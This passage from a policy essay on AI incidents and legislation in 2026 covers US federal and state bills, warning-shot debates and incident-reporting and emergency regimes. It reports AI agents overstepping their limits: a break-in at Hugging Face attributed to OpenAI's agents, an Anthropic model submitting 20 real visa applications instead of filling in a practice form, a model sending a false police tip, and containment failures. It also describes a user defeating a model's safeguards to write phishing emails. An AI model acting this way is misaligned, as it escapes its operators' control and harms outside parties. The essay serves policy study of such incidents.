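- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days.
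- New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The governor signed it in July 2026, so legislators had almost certainly settled the text before the break-in.

Before or around the time of the incident, states had therefore enacted much of what the first federal bills later proposed. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. If Congress had rushed it through in July, the incident could have led to a national law that weakened some state laws.

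Older laws also apply. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on access to computers, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

### What else happened that autumn

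The timing of the Senate's response suggests that the break-in alone did not prompt it. Hawley opened his inquiry seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but only two days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes lawmakers as apparently responding to Coxon too. Other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out that week. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules.

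By then the July break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases. At an event on 24 August, LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, discussed serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced in the weeks before. These later cases probably helped keep attention on the issue, as Kingdon would expect, so nobody can say how much the break-in would have achieved alone.

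Company leaders added to the pressure. Axios (2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. The content of a law was still unsettled. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later, an outcome that Kingdon's model allows for.

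In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other campaign groups asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers.

### The election and the calendar

The midterm elections of 3 November closed the first window for federal legislation. On 10 September, a bipartisan Senate bill had seemed possible within a week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week campaign recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committees by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor.

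Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill left the companies in control of the switch. Kennedy thought nothing larger could pass before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that he and Klobuchar still had no agreement, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

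Senators also disagreed about the policy itself. At Hawley's hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that limits on American companies would help China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate freely when it restricts the internet so tightly.

The election then reopened the question. Democrats won the House, and on 18 November they chose Lieu for their fourth-ranking post there. The SAFE AI outline and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both appeared the next day. The revised bill would set a national minimum instead of overriding state laws, as Trahan's first version would have. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not formally joined the new version. The coalition had asked for a national minimum in September, but the election may better explain the change, since Democrats who expect to run the House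 have less need to offer Republicans limits on state law.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. Sponsors can reintroduce the text of a lapsed bill in the new Congress.

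## How could AI safety advocates prepare for an incident?

The Hugging Face break-in tested an idea that AI safety advocates had debated for years. Some expected a "warning shot" and wanted to have measures ready. Others thought one might never come, or might mainly help someone else.

### Would a warning shot work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attack that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster that served as a warning would come from a much weaker system, so companies could treat it as a reason to build more AI rather than stop. For example, if a terrorist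 used AI to start an epidemic, companies might ask for more freedom to build AI that defends against epidemics.

Others who want a halt have listed criteria an event would have to meet to produce real restraint. It would have to come early enough to act on, and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes nothing like these last two conditions, which are hard to meet. Investigators might never find out where a pathogen came from, and an army that saw AI-controlled drones win a battle would probably want more of them.

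Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near misses rarely make national news. The first AI shock to make national news might be a faked video that sets off a market panic, or a wave of layoffs. Politicians would then turn to unions, employers or experts on misinformation, and specialists in catastrophic risk could be left out. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most because politicians form their positions then and are less swayed by later shocks.

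The events of 2026 support only part of this. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but it led to several bills, and it concerned loss of control, the subject safety specialists cared about most. Later incidents seem to have added to its effect, though none of the bills had become law by early December.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development put more weight on what people believe before an incident. One of them imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Each hospital at first blames something different, such as a power cut or a faulty update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. On this view, people will recognise a warning only if someone has already explained the danger, so advocates should explain it whether or not they expect a disaster.

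A more optimistic argument is that no disaster is needed. On this view, politicians could wait for most kinds of accident to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. If they understood this, they would treat it like the threat of war. California and New York did pass laws on advanced AI in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. However, those laws mostly require disclosure, and getting rival governments to accept limits is much harder. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House study of past crises, doubt that the United States and China will agree to binding limits until the consequences of inaction become too serious.

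### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Some advocates have said openly that they hope for a warning shot, which invites the objection that they are hoping for people to be hurt. A small disaster might prevent a much larger one, but only if it led to the right policy, and the shocks of 1949 and 1957 mostly helped people who wanted more weapons.

Advocates can prepare for an incident without wanting one, just as a hospital can plan for a train crash. Wilkinson and colleagues make this distinction and say that crises are not desirable. Still, an advocate who expects to gain from an incident has a conflict of interest, and may be tempted to exaggerate minor ones or neglect precautions that would prevent incidents. A fair test is whether the advocate supports measures that make incidents less likely, even if that means never having a shock to use.

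### Drafts, staff and allies

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter series on how to influence AI policy after a crisis, recommends proposals short enough to start a negotiation. Advocates should show them to legislative staff well in advance, along with a clear account of the problem. Members of Congress tend to listen to people they already trust, and those are often their own staff. AI companies and their allies understand this too. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered lobbyists work on AI at the federal level.

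One of gabsherm's precedents is the 2008 bank rescue, which began as a three-page Treasury proposal. Another is a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before news broke of SolarWinds, a large hacking campaign against American agencies and companies. As gabsherm acknowledges, the successful proposals in these cases came from inside government. And gabsherm chose these cases because a law passed, so they provide little evidence of how often an outside group with a good draft succeeds.

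To reduce the risk that a shock will favour other groups, Leicht proposes making allies of them beforehand. The coalition letter that ARI helped send to the Senate in September 2026 partly did this. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside groups concerned with catastrophic risk. The letter said that safety rules for children's use of chatbots deserved attention, but did not include them in its minimum demands.

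Preparation can succeed and still do harm, as Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*. Before the attacks of September 2001, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were one faction among several in the Bush administration. The attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, but they seemed to confirm that faction's worldview, and the faction became dominant. The public did not call for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same war as a precedent for turning a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence, if people in government are ready.

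Shlegeris is more worried about what the prepared faction would do with its power. After an AI disaster, that faction might be the people who fear an AI takeover, and they too could choose a bad policy or carry it out badly. Advocates can reduce that risk by showing their drafts to hostile experts while there is still time to change them. The War Department wrote its 1945 atomic energy bill in secret, without this kind of review.

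### Which incidents should companies report?

A reporting system can help prevent incidents and can also establish quickly what happened in one. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory system modelled partly on nuclear power and aviation:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with test results to show that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
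2. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-specialist attack the electricity grid, and then found a user getting such help. It would have to report this even if the attack failed.
3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, describing what happened, the effects and its response so far.
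4. The agency coordinates any emergency action, such as warning the target.
5. The agency can then examine records and the model itself to find the cause, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

In the second and most original step, Ortega would have a developer's staff work out much of what counts as a serious AI hazard before release. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines such a hazard partly by whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which may be hard to judge during an incident. Nuclear regulators already require plants to report weakened safeguards. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that a backup containment barrier had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

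Under this scheme, a developer could make few claims to have little to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release to prevent this. The scheme also covers only models that are already public, so developers would need to write cases for internal use as well to catch an event like the Hugging Face break-in.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes American guidance from October 2026 on AI agents during training and testing, the stage that Ortega leaves out. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an outsider's hidden instructions were the main cause. A control near miss is an event that created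 a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The guidance recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and find the cause before restarting a system, but it is voluntary.

One of Hoefer's examples shows why the definition is useful. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. A rule about cyberattacks or serious harm would probably have missed this case, because nobody hacked anything and the department processed none of the applications.

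Deadlines for reporting already differ. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several, shown here with Ortega's proposal and California's ordinary deadline:

| Rules | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
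| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| European Union code of practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |

A short deadline does not help if the company is slow to notice the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company did not detect it until late September, so even Ortega's 24-hour deadline would have started only then.

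Companies also have a reason not to investigate incidents too closely, because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. To reduce this fear, the European code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports compulsory for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but voluntary for near misses. Voluntary reporting might encourage candour, but companies could withhold their most embarrassing near misses.

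### Emergency measures agreed in advance

Officials who learn from reports that something has gone wrong still have to decide what to do. Zhang and colleagues recommend "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits to particular precautions if a model reaches a particular level of dangerous ability. The developer chooses an ability, such as helping a beginner carry out a damaging cyberattack, and tests for it at set points. The developer might tighten security and add safeguards if the model passes a lower threshold, and stop its release or further development if it passes a higher one.

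Many companies already have such policies, but the companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Zhang and colleagues therefore want Chinese regulators to make the policies compulsory. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and official guidelines sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity.

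A government also needs a plan for systems already in use. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, lists options including restricting access to a model, returning a service to an earlier version, isolating affected systems and working with the companies that supply computing power. Officials should decide in advance who can order each step. Wilkinson and colleagues propose setting the conditions for emergency powers beforehand and keeping those powers under democratic control.

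Officials can rehearse the decisions an incident would require. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. They faced a crisis in which criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks.

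Some decisions would stay hard no matter how much people rehearsed. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, shutting it down could do more immediate harm than leaving it on. If the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, no one can recall every copy, even if ordered to.

### Where nuclear history is a weak guide

Wilkinson and colleagues also want draft treaties ready for a crisis, much as the IAEA's guidelines were before Chernobyl. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* identifies several differences between AI and nuclear technology that make such precedents less reliable.

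Governments built the first bombs, but private companies lead in AI and hold most of the evidence about its failures. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet help, whereas outsiders may learn of an AI incident only if a company tells them. Software is also harder to inspect than uranium. Some researchers propose monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a finished model can be copied.

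AI is used throughout the economy, so limits on it would affect many more businesses than a nuclear test ban did. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Test ban negotiators had years to refine their text, but a draft that defines dangerous AI by today's evaluations could be out of date within months.

Critics of the analogy add that governments agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. That difference seems exaggerated, since Truman and Stalin never agreed on what the problem was.

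### An example: an attack on the power grid

Ortega imagines a user who gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to write convincing emails that could trick an electricity company's staff into letting hackers in. The developer notices and calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the company in time. An investigation then finds the trick that defeated the safeguards, and developers have to test new models against it. There is no blackout, and few people outside the industry need ever hear about the incident. Leicht expects near misses like this to change little politically.

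Now suppose that nobody notices and the power fails across several states for four days. Engineers soon find that hackers got in, but they can't tell from the damaged equipment who wrote the emails. Leicht points out that an AI-assisted cyberattack can look like the work of unusually capable hackers. The AI's developer may be able to find the conversations if it kept them and the attackers used a single account. If the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be no record.

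Legislators would start work before anyone knew. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States, and about three weeks later the government ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. After a blackout, the first proposals would probably be similar rules for electricity companies, or sanctions if the hackers were foreign. If investigators confirmed AI's role in the first week, other proposals would join them:

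- AI companies could ask for public money to build automated defences.
- Safety groups could ask for compulsory testing and incident reports.
- Some members of Congress might want to restrict models that anyone can download.
- Others could offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, combined the two in September 2026.

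Preparation could matter most during the investigation and the first hearings. Investigators who already had access to developers' records might establish AI's role in days instead of months, while Congress was still choosing its witnesses. The first hearings would probably go to committees on energy and homeland security, so advocates who had dealt only with the committees that usually handle AI might arrive after the text of the electricity bill was settled. Advocates who already knew the staff could offer a two-page amendment requiring AI developers to keep records and report misuse. Advocates would also need to agree beforehand whether to give up state laws in return for federal ones, because arguing about it in public will lose them time.

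Preparation could not recover records that nobody kept, or stop a confrontation with a foreign government from crowding out other issues. Advocates would not control who chaired the committees, whether the President wanted a law, or how soon Congress left for an election. They might also have prepared for the wrong incident. For example, a bill about AI agents that escape their operators' control would do little about people who deliberately use a model to attack a power company.
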